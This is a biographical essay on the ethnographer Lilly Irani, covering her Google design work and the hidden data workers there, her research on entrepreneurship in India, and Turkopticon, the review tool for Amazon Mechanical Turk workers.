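# Lilly Irani's career: from designer at Google to professor at UC San Diego

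## Computer science at Stanford and design work at Google, 1998–2007

Lilly Irani is a computer scientist and ethnographer who teaches in the Department of Communication at the University of California, San Diego. She designed software at Google in the mid-2000s, then earned a doctorate. With the programmer Six Silberman, she created Turkopticon, a website where people who do small paid tasks online review those who hire them. Her writing comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because much of it concerns data work, the human labor of labeling, cleaning, transcribing and checking the data that AI systems depend on. She gave a five-minute talk on the subject, "The Labor that Makes AI 'Magic'", for the White House's technology policy office and AI Now, a research institute at New York University.

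Irani's work draws on several fields that are rarely found in the same department. Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the branch of computer science that studies how people use computer systems and how to design them. Someone in HCI might watch customers give up halfway through an online form, work out why, and redesign the form. Science and technology studies (STS) is the social and historical study of how people make science and technology and whom the results serve. Ethnography is a method in which researchers closely observe people in their own setting for a long time, often while taking part in what they do. When Irani and Kelty, an anthropologist, discussed her research, she attributed the ethnographer's advantage to time. She said people inside a project move on after a few months or a couple of years, while an observer who stays for five or ten years can see frictions that those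 people had learned to accept as natural or as their own fault.

### Stanford, 1998–2004

Irani earned bachelor's and master's degrees in computer science at Stanford University. European Forum Alpbach's *Dr. Lilly Irani*, a profile from an Austrian conference, lists the bachelor's degree as running from 1998 to 2004 and the master's from 2002 to 2004, so she worked on both at once for two years. Her master's concentrated on human-computer interaction (HCI).

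Irani's bachelor's degree is in computer science, as both the Alpbach forum and her department, in UC San Diego's *Lilly Irani*, list it. Some biographers give the subject as Science, Technology and Society, probably because she also took honors in Stanford's program in that field. The biographical note in Leuphana University's *Prof. Dr. Lilly Irani* gives her degrees as computer science with "HCI, STS" in brackets. In *Chasing Innovation*, her book on entrepreneurship in India, Irani (2019) thanks a friend for proofreading her undergraduate thesis, which would fit an honors program.

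Irani was also a teaching assistant from 2001 to 2004. Her first two publications also came out of Stanford computing courses, and both dealt with the shortage of women in them. Yasuhara (2003), in *Studying the Gender Gap in Undergraduate Computer Science*, reported that women's share of American computer science degrees peaked at 37 percent in 1984 and was only 27 or 28 percent through the 1990s, while their share was rising in the life sciences, the physical sciences, engineering and mathematics. The gap opened before college. In 2002 only 784 women nationwide took the harder of the two Advanced Placement exams in computer science, which students take in secondary school for college credit, and they made up 10 percent of the candidates.

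Eric Roberts, Marina Kassianidou and Lilly Irani published *Encouraging women in computer science* in the June 2002 bulletin of SIGCSE, the computer science education group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Roberts had already written about Stanford's use of undergraduates as teaching assistants in introductory programming. The five-page paper described strategies that Stanford had adopted over the previous decade to encourage women in the field. The three acknowledged that cultural expectations raise some of the barriers well before college, but argued that departments could still recruit and retain more women. They thought departments should try because women were losing opportunities and society was losing people with technical skills it badly needed.

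The share of women among Stanford's computer science undergraduates then fell from 24 percent in 1999/2000 to 13 percent by 2007, according to Campus Technology's *Stanford CS Taking Steps to Reverse Female Brain Drain* (2007). By the university's own count, which combines degrees in computer science and electrical engineering, the women's share later rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 31 percent in 2017. These figures show that a department could take the paper's advice seriously for ten years and still see the share of women fall. They don't settle whether the strategies of the 1990s worked, since nobody knows what the share would have been without them.

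Irani's second paper turned from the practices of departments to how students affect one another. *Understanding gender and confidence in CS course culture* (Irani, 2004) appeared in the proceedings of SIGCSE's annual symposium, which met in Norfolk, Virginia, that March and accepted 28 percent of the papers submitted. Irani studied the women in the first systems course of Stanford's core curriculum. Systems courses teach how programs use the machine they run on. The women were a minority in what she described as a divided culture, and they had to establish their competence before they could have a legitimate place in it. She found that their confidence owed a great deal to social factors, such as gendered styles of self-presentation and communication, and that objective measures of ability did not explain it. Two students who could do the problem sets equally well might therefore differ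 in whether they felt they belonged in the field, because only one of them talked like an expert.

Yasuhara's review of ten studies of why students stay in or leave computing and the sciences also identified self-confidence as one of four groups of factors, along with teaching, earlier experience and social influences. In the best known of the ten, researchers interviewed 97 computer science majors at Carnegie Mellon University every semester. Yasuhara also warned that results from one institution may not apply to others, because a survey of 23 departments in Virginia found that the proportion of women who stayed in the major varied widely between departments. Irani's explanation is plausible for other institutions, but her evidence is narrower than the Carnegie Mellon study's because it comes from a single course at Stanford.

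### A user experience designer

Irani worked as a user experience designer at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, from 2003 to 2007, starting before she had finished at Stanford. User experience designers decide what people see on a screen, what they can do there and in what order, and work out the details with the engineers who write the code.

Google's *Human-Computer Interaction and Visualization*, the company's account of the wider field, dates from after Irani's time there and describes researchers more than designers, but the outlook is recognizable. Google's HCI staff invent, build and try out large systems in real use, and they count the work as a success only when it improves things for users. Because users are the people at the screen, a designer can fully meet this standard without ever thinking about the people whose paid labor goes into what appears there. That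 omission matters for what Irani wrote later.

Little of what she designed at Google is on the public record. A study of television and the rhythms of time in the home, which she wrote with Robin Jeffries and Andrea Knight for the journal *Personal and Ubiquitous Computing*, may date from her time there. But it came out in 2010, three years after she left, and UC San Diego lists it among her articles without mentioning Google, so the connection is a guess. Irani herself has described one piece of product work, because it bothered her.

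### The people who checked the advertisements

Before running advertisements beside its search results, Google checked that they did not lead to pornography or alcohol sales. Software could not decide every case with confidence, so the company hired workers in India to look at the links while advertisers waited. In an interview with Monika Sengul-Jones, then also at UC San Diego, Irani explained that she had to design the interface for that wait. It had to tell customers that Google was checking their link without revealing that people were doing the checking. According to Irani and Sengul-Jones in *Difference Work*, the customer probably imagined some magical algorithm, and that impression was good for business and the stock price.

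The checkers in India were one group among several. Irani (2023), in *Encountering Innovation, Countering Innovation*, recalls that Google needed workers she never met to help moderate advertisements and tune the search algorithm. They worked through a "ratings" platform called EWOQ, which she spells out as External Workforce Optimization Quality. They classified things that programs could not, and their judgments also served as examples to train the automation. In 2019 the researchers Mary Gray and Siddharth Suri called such people "ghost workers", and Irani comments that they used to be her coworkers.

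Some of these people were out of sight because they worked far away, and Google used access rules to keep others out of sight on its own grounds. Irani told Sengul-Jones that temporary workers who processed data could not enter the central campus. She called this arrangement of screens and buildings "architectures of invisibility", and said it allowed engineers and managers to believe in the company's motto, "don't be evil", and to feel that they were improving the world.

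She had written about the subject for general readers in *Justice for “Data Janitors”* (2015), an essay for the online magazine *Public Books*. It opens with the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's remark that sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Irani attributes the apparent magic to hidden labor. A search engine or an advertising system seems to run by itself when the people who help run it are out of sight, and engineers then get the credit for their work. The word "janitors" conveys these workers' low status, even though the admired work depends on their cleaning up first.

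This is Irani's own account, and she published it long after the events. The *Public Books* essay appeared eight years after she left Google, and the 2023 essay sixteen years after. Her dates can be slightly off. The 2023 essay says Amazon launched Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid tasks, in 2006, but it opened in 2005. She gives no headcounts or wages for the Google workers, and her description of them partly reflects the years she later spent with workers on Amazon's platform. She can testify first-hand that she designed a screen that hid the checkers, but she is inferring what advertisers believed when they saw it and how their belief affected the share price. Google may also have had more mundane reasons for silence, such as giving dishonest advertisers less information to exploit. Her argument can still hold, because it depends on the screen's effect, which was to show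 customers a machine and hide the people who did part of the work.

The account is in tension with an earlier paper in which Irani, Roberts and Kassianidou favored bringing women into computer science partly because society needed more people with technical skills. Irani told Sengul-Jones that faith in magical algorithms supports America's confidence that engineers create so much value, and therefore the drive for more science and engineering graduates. She added that technology companies want more diverse programmers and chief executives to the extent that this brings them new products, while the jobs where women and people of color are most numerous, from building maintenance to technical writing, stay undervalued. A woman in a Stanford systems course still has every reason to want a fair hearing, but opening engineering jobs to more people does not by itself help the person checking links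 in India, which is the problem Irani went on to study.

### Leaving the industry

Irani was still at Google in 2006 when she began editing *Ambidextrous*, a magazine for researchers, academics and designers about the people and processes of design, and she edited it until 2008. In 2007 she taught in Stanford's product design program as an associate lecturer and started a doctorate at the University of California, Irvine.

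Irani gives her fullest explanation of the change in *Turkopticon* (2025), a chapter on the history of that project. She recalls that she and Silberman both came to graduate school as "tech workers", in her case after four years at Google, where she had encountered data workers and disagreed with how they were treated. She also attributes her sympathy to her mother's experience as an undervalued secretarial data worker in the 1970s. She refers to her own "years of alienated technology labor", so she was discontented on her own behalf as well. These passages explain her choice of subject better than they explain her resignation, since the chapter is about organizing workers and she uses her Google years to show why she took their side.

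On her UC San Diego site, Irani counts her ten years as a computer scientist among the sources of her research problems. That figure must include her time at Stanford, since she spent only four of those years at Google. The Social Science Research Council describes her as an ethnographer, a designer and a former technology worker, and she told Kelty that she writes as an "ex-technology worker" addressing other workers.

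In the interview with Sengul-Jones, Irani recalled that Google was opening offices in India while she was designing in California. American software workers around her worried that their jobs would go there, and American designers who interviewed Indian candidates by telephone relied on stereotypes to make sense of them. She remembered it as a vortex of "screen-mediated contact" and the anxieties it produced. Three years after leaving Google, she was in New Delhi as a doctoral researcher.

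## The doctorate at UC Irvine and the book on innovation in India, 2007–2020

Irani worked on her doctorate from 2007 to 2013, according to European Forum Alpbach. UC San Diego lists it as a PhD in Informatics with a feminist emphasis. Informatics at the University of California, Irvine, combines the design of computer systems with the study of the people and organizations that use them, and Irani did both. She started Turkopticon with Silberman during the same years she began studying designers in India.

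Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who had taken up social theory long before Irani did, supervised her. In the acknowledgments of *Chasing Innovation*, she thanks him for letting students challenge the assumptions of HCI, his own field. Keith Murphy, an anthropologist, taught her that people are not "cultural dopes", the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's phrase for people who merely act out what their culture prescribes. From Kavita Philip, in women's studies, she learned to treat capitalism, race and gender as part of how technology works. Irani tries to respect both lessons in the book, although there is a slight tension between avoiding explaining people by the forces around them and taking those forces into account.

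Irani had a National Science Foundation graduate fellowship, and Intel paid for pilot fieldwork through a program at Irvine. A Fulbright-Nehru fellowship, which the Indian and American governments fund jointly, supported the main research in Delhi, where she was based at Jawaharlal Nehru University in 2010.

### Postcolonial computing

By then HCI researchers had become interested in designing for poorer countries, but screens that made sense to Americans kept confusing people elsewhere, as did designers' methods for finding out what people wanted. In *Postcolonial Computing*, presented at CHI, the field's main conference, Irani, Vertesi, Dourish, Philip and Georgia Tech's Rebecca Grinter (2010) argued that better adaptation to "other" cultures would not fix this. They borrowed from postcolonial studies, which examine how the inequalities of colonial rule outlast the colonies.

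They objected first to treating culture as a fixed set of national traits. One of the five had spent a summer at a multinational company that was developing home sensors for elderly people and hoped to sell them in Brazil, Russia, India and China. There was little money for travel, so the company sent the researcher to immigrant families in a mid-sized American town to learn how each "culture" thought about aging. The families called themselves American in some situations and foreign in others, which a popular framework that scores nations on their average traits could not account for. The framework also described culture at a single moment, so it was of little use to designers who hope to change how people live. They proposed instead a "generative" view, in which people make and remake culture in everyday dealings and each person takes part in several cultures at once, including those of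 a profession, a class and a family.

The second objection was to how development projects define problems. An American health charity, called "HealthWorks" in the paper, hired an Indian design firm to place prototype water filters in poor households. The charity imagined families who drank from a dirty river and often fell ill, but the designers drove hundreds of kilometers between villages and found few of them. Many villagers were content with their water or even proud of it. Others complained of too much fluoride in the wells, which the filter could not remove. "Where is the poverty?!" one designer cried. HealthWorks kept its filter because cheap technology for removing bacteria already existed in richer markets, while a fluoride filter would have taken longer to research. The team loosened its criteria until it had enough households. Local activists were pressing for a public solution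 to the fluoride at the time.

The remaining two cases concern who may design and who may speak. The Brazilian company Unitron built a computer compatible with Apple's Macintosh by reverse engineering, or studying a finished product to learn how to make a similar one. Apple had no intellectual property protection for the machine in Brazil, but it used its economic weight to have the work redefined as piracy. In Australia, a Yolngu woman who taught university classes by video could not tell one story from where she was living because she lacked the authority to tell it on that land. She had that authority in her home settlement, but the phone signal there was poor.

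Irani and colleagues then redescribed design as three activities. In engagement, designers meet the people they design for. In articulation, they turn what they learned into a list of needs, and in translation they turn those needs into a machine. Each step involves choices that can be mistaken for matters of technique. One Laptop per Child, a project to give cheap computers to schoolchildren, articulated poverty as the lack of a personal computer. It then built a laptop with small keys, which suited children but made the machine harder for the rest of the family to share.

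None of the four cases follows a design project carried out in the new way. A designer persuaded by the paper would know to ask who was missing from a meeting with villagers and with what authority each person spoke, but would get little help in choosing between two filters. The five presented their idea as a "sensibility" and said they did not mean to criticize current work, a modest claim given how much of that work they question in their second case.

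A second paper with the same main title, *Postcolonial Computing* (Philip, Irani and Dourish, 2012), moved the discussion from HCI into STS. Philip, Irani and Dourish argued that postcolonial research can raise new questions as well as widen the answers to old ones. They offered analytical and practical "tactics" to help scholars move past regret over past biases. Irani later used one of these tactics by asking what work is ruled out when a new technical order takes hold. Unitron's clone is an obvious answer, and she returned to it in 2023.

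### Fieldwork in a Delhi studio

Irani wrote up the Delhi research in her dissertation, *Designing Citizens in Transnational India* (2013). She then spent several more years turning it into *Chasing Innovation*, which Princeton University Press published in March 2019. She told Kelty in an interview, *Lilly Irani on her book, Chasing Innovation* (2019), that she had fantasized about writing a graphic novel called "Design: A Tragedy" instead. Most chapters of *Chasing Innovation* follow a tragic pattern, in which capable people do their best and run into something they can't change.

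The book centers on a product design and research studio in Delhi that Irani calls DevDesign. She met its members through a colleague at Google. They included engineers, filmmakers, economists and business graduates, many of whom had left corporate jobs for work that would mean something to them and to the country. She did fourteen months of fieldwork, mostly between 2009 and 2012, and returned every year until 2017. At first she took notes and helped with small tasks, and later she organized events, analyzed research and taught. She followed the studio's projects to Ahmedabad, Bangalore, Hyderabad, villages in Andhra Pradesh, Sri Lanka and Silicon Valley, and read government plans and World Bank reports alongside her notes.

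The studio treated her as a useful emissary from California. "You're just like us," a graphic designer told her after six months. She had arrived hoping to learn how to design responsibly, but she writes that a project for a water filter nobody wanted ended that hope. Her closeness to the studio also limited what she could learn from its cooks, cleaners and couriers. They joked with her but said little about their work, because they saw her, accurately in her view, as on their employers' side.

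### How development became a call to entrepreneurship

The argument of *Chasing Innovation* starts with an older division of labor. After independence in 1947, India's Planning Commission drew up Five Year Plans, and the model citizens were the farmers and factory workers who carried them out. From 1991 the government liberalized the economy, opening it to private and foreign business. It also gave up its monopoly on planning the future and asked entrepreneurs to take on that role. Irani calls the resulting ideal "entrepreneurial citizenship", the promise that a person can build a business, create value and build the nation all at once.

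She traces the ideal through changes in law. The Citizenship Act of 2003 gave Indians in Silicon Valley and other wealthy places new rights to invest in India. It initially left out laborers in the Middle East, although they sent more money home. Parliament later allowed one person to form a company and required large firms to spend part of their profits on social responsibility. From 2016, that spending could include start-up incubators at elite universities. By 2015 the government had replaced the Planning Commission with NITI Aayog, a think tank it described as a support system for innovation and entrepreneurship.

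Elections and protest also shaped the ideal. In the 1990s policy makers had celebrated the rich "global Indian" of the technology industry. Voters were less enthusiastic, and the governing party's surprise defeat in 2004 changed how business lobbies talked. Officials and the World Bank began to speak of "inclusive growth", in which entrepreneurs would make money by serving the poor. Irani writes that policy makers valued entrepreneurship partly as a protection against public anger. Her evidence includes a televised panel at the World Economic Forum in 2011, where Indian and international officials discussed jobs for the young during the Arab uprisings.

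Irani then describes how people are sorted into innovators and those they innovate for, even though in principle everyone is a potential entrepreneur. The Planning Commission put a woman selling colored powder on the cover of a 2012 report on entrepreneurship, but filled it with recommendations for high-technology ventures. Irani compares three influential men who disagreed about where innovation comes from. The economist Arvind Subramanian looked to highly educated managers and investors, the telecommunications engineer Sam Pitroda to engineers who solve villagers' problems, and the management professor Anil Gupta to villagers themselves, whose inventions he collected on long walks through the countryside. All three still pictured a few people inventing and many receiving what they invented. Irani calls the recipients the innovators' "others".

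The studio did this sorting through small decisions about whom to invite and whose opinion to ask. It welcomed chefs and literature enthusiasts to brainstorms if they enjoyed the company, but it gave orders to tailors and tea sellers. People made a similar judgment when they called a clever repair either innovation or *jugaad*, a Hindi word for a workaround.

Earlier anthropologists had criticized experts for "rendering technical", or recasting a political problem as one that their own tools could solve. Irani adds a second process, "rendering entrepreneurial". While experts who render a problem technical claim to know the answer, entrepreneurs expect to fail, learn from it and try again, which makes the poor the subjects of endless experiments. She describes this as "disciplining progress without disciplining people", since funders can allow many ideas and pay for the few that suit them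 without censoring anybody.

Irani resists the simpler story that Indians had copied Silicon Valley. The studio's director told her it would be arrogant to claim they could solve a problem, and people spoke instead of "doing their bit" for the nation, a phrase rooted in decades of nationalism. In the interview, Irani and Kelty also discussed why small projects must grow. A professor at India's National Institute of Design had said that anyone serious about designing toilets should move to a village and keep adjusting the design for ten years, but investors want something they can replicate quickly.

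The weakest part of Irani's argument is the claim that entrepreneurship diverts people from political movements. She shows that officials feared unrest and that funding steered projects. But she also describes the people around the studio as avoiding protest and formal politics, and it is hard to know how many of them would have joined a movement without the design workshops.

### The hackathon

*Hackathons and the Making of Entrepreneurial Citizenship* (Irani, 2015) provides the most detailed case. A hackathon is a short, intense event at which volunteers build a software prototype, or "demo". This one lasted five days and led up to a Delhi festival of design and activism. The convener, a studio partner she calls Vipin, chose "open governance" as the theme. Thirty people applied, all professionals or students fluent in English. He chose seven, including Irani, who wanted to see what her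 training could do when no company or foundation was paying for it.

Vipin saw law as a kind of code. He proposed a website where citizens would find loopholes in draft bills, expecting better text to produce better government. Prem, a legal anthropologist who had followed land law from Delhi ministries to villages in Maharashtra, told the group that improving the text would change little because local officials, police and mining companies used the law more or less as they liked. He also pointed out that poor Indians were often closely involved with their local politicians, whom they needed and who needed their votes.

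The group came to favor a different plan. Its software would alert activists and charities to new bills, and they would organize discussions among people without internet access, who were then roughly nine in ten Indians. The site would collect photographs and scanned papers recording people's demands and present them to the elected representative.

Prem warned that this would take "REAL footwork" with existing organizations, and the format left no time for it. A skilled programmer could build a basic website in half an hour from ready-made parts, but no such parts existed for village radio or telephone systems. One engineer described the method as imagining the large version and then "Cut. Cut. Cut. Cut." The event also excluded people who could not give five unpaid days. Prem had a family to care for and grant applications to write, and he was shocked that the others thought working from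 morning to night was fun.

He walked out after a hard argument with Vipin, whom he had come to see as a technocrat who mistrusted democracy. A designer at the festival attributed this to political inflexibility and said her college screened out such applicants at interview. Vipin told Irani that he picked participants for "comfort", because with so little time he could not include people who saw things too differently.

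The others kept Prem's plan. On the morning of the launch they had a page with broken links and a database that did almost nothing, so Irani and another designer presented slides and collected some business cards. Two years later the demo was still sitting on Irani's laptop, and none of the festival's other workshop projects had lasted either. This surprised nobody, because people around the studio saw the world as too complex to predict. They considered failed attempts normal and saw no reason to question the method.

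Irani concludes that hackathons only sometimes produce technology but always produce "subjects", people who learn to see themselves as agents of change by working quickly with others like them. She connects this to an impatience with electoral democracy among middle-class Indians, some of whom admired the single-party governments of Singapore and China. Her evidence on exclusion is strong, since the convener explained whom he kept out and why. Her evidence that the event produced subjects is weaker, and "rehearses", a verb she also uses, fits what she saw better than "produces". Most participants already believed in building things when they arrived, and Prem, who came hoping that software would let him act as well as criticize, left angry.

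Other researchers have argued that socially minded hackathons can build lasting ties between institutions and communities. Kelty similarly told Irani that people at such events do experience working as a collective, but then wrongly credit the software or the coworking space. Irani agreed that the feeling was real, but replied that it depends on excluding other people, from the factory workers who assemble the computers to the cleaners who look after the studio, and that it needs to be redirected toward solidarity with them.

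### Reception

Some academics told Irani that her work didn't fit the way scholars studied media in South Asia, and that she should study "real India" in a smaller city or in villages. Irani granted that such research is very important, but she argues that development in India has become a financial opportunity for private business, and that nobody can understand how the state encourages this without studying the relatively elite people who do the work. *Chasing Innovation* also questions the phrase "real India", because the split between a modern India and a "real" one is among the ideas that separate innovators from everyone else.

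The reply justifies studying designers, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the book also makes claims about the people designers act upon. It claims, for instance, that the studio's empathy served users only as far as investors' interests allowed. Irani met many of those people in the company of the designers, and ten of the eleven conferences and workshops she attended were mainly in English. Her evidence is stronger on how designers used villagers' stories than on what villagers thought of the designers.

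In *Development Dialogue*, a review for an Indian book magazine, Rao (2019) called the book compelling and drew from it a practical warning that start-ups cannot replace grassroots work or excuse governments from doing theirs. He credited Irani with nearly a decade of fieldwork at the studio, which exaggerates the fourteen months and series of return visits she spent there.

According to the UCSD Design Lab, the book won the 2019 Diana Forsythe Prize and the International Communication Association's 2020 Outstanding Book Award. The Forsythe Prize honors feminist anthropological work on science, technology and labor, and is named for an anthropologist who studied the builders of early AI systems.

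### Innovation as an ideology

In *Chasing Innovation*, Irani treated innovation as a label that some people manage to win for their work. She made the point more sharply in the 2023 essay that also describes her Google coworkers. There she distinguishes innovation as an analyst's concept, which is meant to explain how technology changes, from innovation as an ideology, which people in power use to decide which new things deserve money and which deserve punishment. She agrees with two other scholars that the analyst's concept does not work: "There is no 'there' there." The ideology still has to be studied because governments act on it.

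Irani's local example is San Diego, which borrowed $30 million in 2017 to install more than 3,000 streetlights with cameras and microphones. The city promoted them as a platform for entrepreneurs to solve urban problems, but the police became the main users. Residents had their own ways of keeping people safe, such as block parties and conflict mediation programs, but these did not count as innovation and attracted far less enthusiasm.

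Another example came from her mother, who worked for IBM in Iran in the 1970s and remembered the company throwing computers into the sea, perhaps to keep them from the Soviet Union. Irani could not confirm the story for Iran, though historians passed on similar accounts from Lebanon and Finland. She uses it to illustrate how things get destroyed or forbidden so that others can keep their lead. The Iranians and Soviets who sought those machines wanted what other people already had, not something new. She therefore prefers to defend "rights of creation", which include the right to copy, repair and adapt. The phrase comes from a study of Unitron's Macintosh clone.

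The distinction is hard to maintain, even for Irani. In the same essay, she regrets that the city has yet to recognize its violence prevention groups as "the innovations the city needs". Here she uses the word as praise and assumes that some things really are innovations.

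## Turkopticon and the workers of Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2008–2026

Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) began as a way to find duplicate product listings on Amazon. Sellers often listed the same product under different names, and the company's engineers couldn't write software that reliably found the duplicates. Silberman and Irani describe in *Operating an employer reputation system* how the engineers built a website where Amazon employees could mark duplicates in spare moments. In November 2005, Amazon launched a public version where workers were paid and other companies could post tasks. It is named after an eighteenth-century chess machine that toured Europe with a human player hidden inside. Irani, who had come across similar data work at Google, began studying MTurk as a doctoral student.

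### Tasks, rejections and approval rates

The people and companies that Amazon called requesters posted tasks in batches and set a price for each task. One batch held 136,725 tasks, each paying four cents for finding images of real estate agents. Workers chose a task and submitted the result. The requester could approve the work and pay, or reject it for any reason and pay nothing. Amazon's terms gave requesters full rights to everything workers submitted, including rejected work, so a requester could keep the result and refuse to pay. The same terms made workers independent contractors, with no right to a minimum wage.

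Software often decided whether to pay workers. In an example from Silberman and Irani, a requester sends the same photograph to two workers for labeling. If their labels match, the program pays both. If they differ, it sends the photograph to a third worker and pays the two who agree. This catches careless work cheaply, but a worker who gives an unusual but correct answer also goes unpaid.

When a requester rejected a task, the worker lost the payment and their approval rate fell. This rate was the share of a worker's submitted tasks that requesters had accepted, and requesters used it to decide who could see their tasks. The default minimum was 95 percent, as Ross, Irani and colleagues noted in *Who are the Crowdworkers?* (2010). A rejection usually lowered the rate more for workers with fewer accepted tasks.

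Illustration: two imaginary workers with perfect records each receive 100 rejections.

| | Newer worker | Veteran |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Approval rate before | 100% | 100% |
| Calculation after 100 rejections | 1,000 ÷ 1,100 | 100,000 ÷ 100,100 |
| Approval rate after | about 90.9% | about 99.9% |
| Further accepted tasks needed to reach 99% | 8,900 | none |

The newer worker would lose access to most ordinary tasks and would have to rebuild their approval rate on the worst-paid ones. A worker quoted in Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023) saw their rate fall to 96 percent after one requester rejected 57 tasks, and expected to need about 5,000 more tasks to return to 99 percent. Workers call it a mass rejection when a requester refuses a whole batch like this.

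### How Turkopticon worked

In 2008 Irani took a course at Irvine with the artist Beatriz da Costa on "tactical media", a kind of activist art that uses media to provoke and interrupt. She put a task on MTurk that asked workers to write their own bill of rights. Of the 67 who answered, 35 felt that requesters regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, and 26 wanted faster payment. Only seven mentioned a minimum wage or minimum payment. Some wanted a union, while others said without being asked that they did not. Irani and Silberman concluded that the workers shared few values but had some practical problems in common, and they designed for those problems.

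Irani sketched software for rating employers, da Costa told her to make it, and Silberman helped her build it. Irani's history of the project gives 2009 as its founding year, while *Breaking News*, an announcement by the organization Turkopticon later became, gives 2008. The years probably differ because the survey and design date from 2008, but workers began posting reviews in early 2009.

After finishing a task, a worker could fill out a form scoring the requester on four qualities: communicativity (answering workers' concerns), generosity (paying well for the time a task took), fairness (in approving and rejecting work), and promptness (in approving work and paying). The worker also had to write a comment. Turkopticon filed the review under the requester's Amazon identification number. When another worker browsed MTurk with the Turkopticon extension installed, the extension read the identification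 numbers on the page and put a small button beside each requester's name. Moving the mouse over the button showed the average scores and a link to the full reviews, so workers could check a requester before accepting a task.

The four scores let a worker who cared about quick payment ignore the rest. They were also crude, because a job averaging $2 an hour might seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States, and the site averaged both workers' scores together. To protect reviewers from retaliation, the site hid part of their e-mail addresses. It still linked each person's reviews, because requesters tried to praise themselves and readers needed a way to judge who was writing.

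Turkopticon was of no use without reviews, so Irani and Silberman accepted help from Dolores Labs, a crowdsourcing company later renamed CrowdFlower, which paid workers to write the first 300. Its chief executive thought better information would make the labor market fairer, while Irani and Silberman wanted to draw attention to exploitation in it. Irani later told Sengul-Jones that the company turned out to pay poorly and that its workers sued it.

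The name Turkopticon is a joke on the panopticon, a prison whose inmates behave because a guard may be watching. Irani and Silberman hoped that requesters would behave better if they knew workers could review them. In a 2014 experiment that Silberman and Irani call "ethically fraught", economists found that effective wages were about 40 percent higher from requesters with good reputations than from those with neutral or bad ones. Requesters with good reputations also attracted workers nearly twice as fast as those with bad ones. These results show that the scores were informative and that workers acted on them, but not that bad requesters reformed.

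### Who did the work, and why requesters did not see them

Ross and colleagues, including Silberman, tried to find out who the workers were. They combined four of their own surveys from 2009 with two from 2008 by Panos Ipeirotis of New York University. The six surveys each had between 300 and 1,010 respondents. In their own surveys, they paid ten cents for about two minutes' work and removed the usual minimum approval rate so that anyone could answer.

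The share of Mechanical Turk workers who were in India rose from 5 percent in November 2008 to 36 percent a year later. Workers earned just under $2 an hour on average. About 18 percent of respondents sometimes or always needed the money to make basic ends meet (27 percent in India and 14 percent in the United States). These figures undermined the common picture of people earning pocket money in their coffee breaks, although most respondents did not depend on the income.

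The survey answers could not be checked, and they came only from people willing to take surveys. The Indian share also jumped between surveys by different researchers, who used different advertising and pay. Ross and colleagues replied that the same trends appeared, perhaps less dramatically, in their last three surveys, which used almost identical methods. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

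In their 2013 paper on Turkopticon for the CHI conference, Irani and Silberman argued that "human computation", the use of people as parts of a computer program, depends on keeping the workers invisible. A programmer could request human judgments with a few lines of code, much as one requests data from a server. This let employers see themselves as builders of innovative technology and forget that they were responsible for workers' conditions. Irani's project page at UC San Diego lists the paper as a best-paper winner at the conference, which accepted 20 percent of submissions.

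Irani drew on interviews with four employers and conversations with many others. One large requester, Dahn Tamir, told her that reading a worker's e-mail cost more than the worker had earned. The head of a start-up used complaints to find faults in his software but rarely went back to pay the people who complained. These interviews clearly show how disputes went unresolved. They are weaker evidence that this happened because workers were invisible to employers, since Tamir himself cited cost. A requester with a thousand workers doing penny tasks might ignore their e-mails even after meeting every worker.

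The two also recognized a problem with their own success. Turkopticon made MTurk safer to use, which helped to sustain and legitimize it.

### Dynamo

Turkopticon helped workers avoid bad requesters, but it gave them no way to decide together what to demand. Irani worked on this problem with Niloufar Salehi, a Stanford graduate student, and Michael Bernstein, a Stanford assistant professor of computer science, according to Campus Technology's *Researchers Help Online Workers Act on Grievances* (2015). They spent more than a year in workers' forums and discussed the project with over 100 workers. Two of those workers, Kristy Milland and one known as Clickhappier, became co-authors of the resulting paper.

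*We Are Dynamo* (2015), by Salehi, Irani and colleagues, describes a website designed for workers who feared losing their accounts. To join, a worker completed a small MTurk task and received a one-time code, and the site kept no record connecting the code to the worker. Members appeared under random names such as "light_dragonfly". Anyone could propose an idea in 140 characters, and the idea became a campaign once it had 25 votes in favor and more votes for than against.

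In six months, 470 workers registered and discussed 22 ideas, two of which became campaigns. The first began after a researcher posted fake reviews on Turkopticon, apparently as part of the economists' experiment. Workers wrote ethical guidelines for academics who use MTurk, and 171 workers and 45 researchers signed them. The guidelines gave workers something to cite when they complained to a university's ethics board, one of the few bodies that could hold a requester to account. For the second campaign, workers wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, to show that they were people who deserved respect. They published 21 letters, which *The Guardian* and other outlets covered.

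Both campaigns nearly failed. Salehi and colleagues call the two dangers "stalling", when people lose momentum and drift away, and "friction", when a decision sets them against one another. The guidelines stalled half-written until one worker spent twenty hours finishing a draft. To keep the campaigns going, the researchers set deadlines for arguments, made changes that they offered to undo, found journalists and restated angry posts in calmer language. They admit that they could not have automated this work. Dynamo's design is also hard to judge because nobody knows how far the workers would have got with the website alone.

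### "Design saviors"

By early 2016 Turkopticon had about 290,000 reviews of 42,000 requesters, and journalists had been writing about it for years. Workers who followed the coverage disliked much of it. One headline called the tool "Union 2.0". One worker wrote on a forum that such stories made MTurk workers look like dopes who needed clever designers to rescue them. Milland, who ran one of the largest forums, noticed that articles about "digital sweatshops" also advertised MTurk to new requesters, who read that people would work for a dollar or two an hour and arrived expecting to pay that.

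In *Stories We Tell About Labor* (2016), Irani and Silberman accepted the criticism and named the pattern the "design savior complex". They had built Turkopticon to make workers visible, but its fame drew attention to the designers, and the coverage left out what workers built for themselves. A worker known as Miku had been running a copy of Turkopticon for times when the main site was slow, which the founders discovered only in 2013. Another worker wrote a program that put Turkopticon's scores into forum posts.

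Irani and Silberman began refusing to help with a story unless the journalist also spoke to workers. They also turned down a start-up that wanted to buy Turkopticon, because they believed that workers' reviews had created much of its value and were not theirs to sell. They thought recognizing workers' creativity would not be enough, because the companies above the workers already profited from it without paying for it.

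### From software to worker leadership

In her history of Turkopticon, Irani judges its first ten years harshly. She writes that 20,000 workers a month used it at its peak, yet Amazon did nothing about the sources of the harm they reported. She says Amazon outsourced "repair and worker care" to Turkopticon and the workers' forums without asking, while the volunteers who maintained the site burned out. According to the website of IG Metall, the German union where Silberman went to work, there was hope that an outside rating system would prompt Amazon to build its own. Amazon executives instead said that "the community handles the problems".

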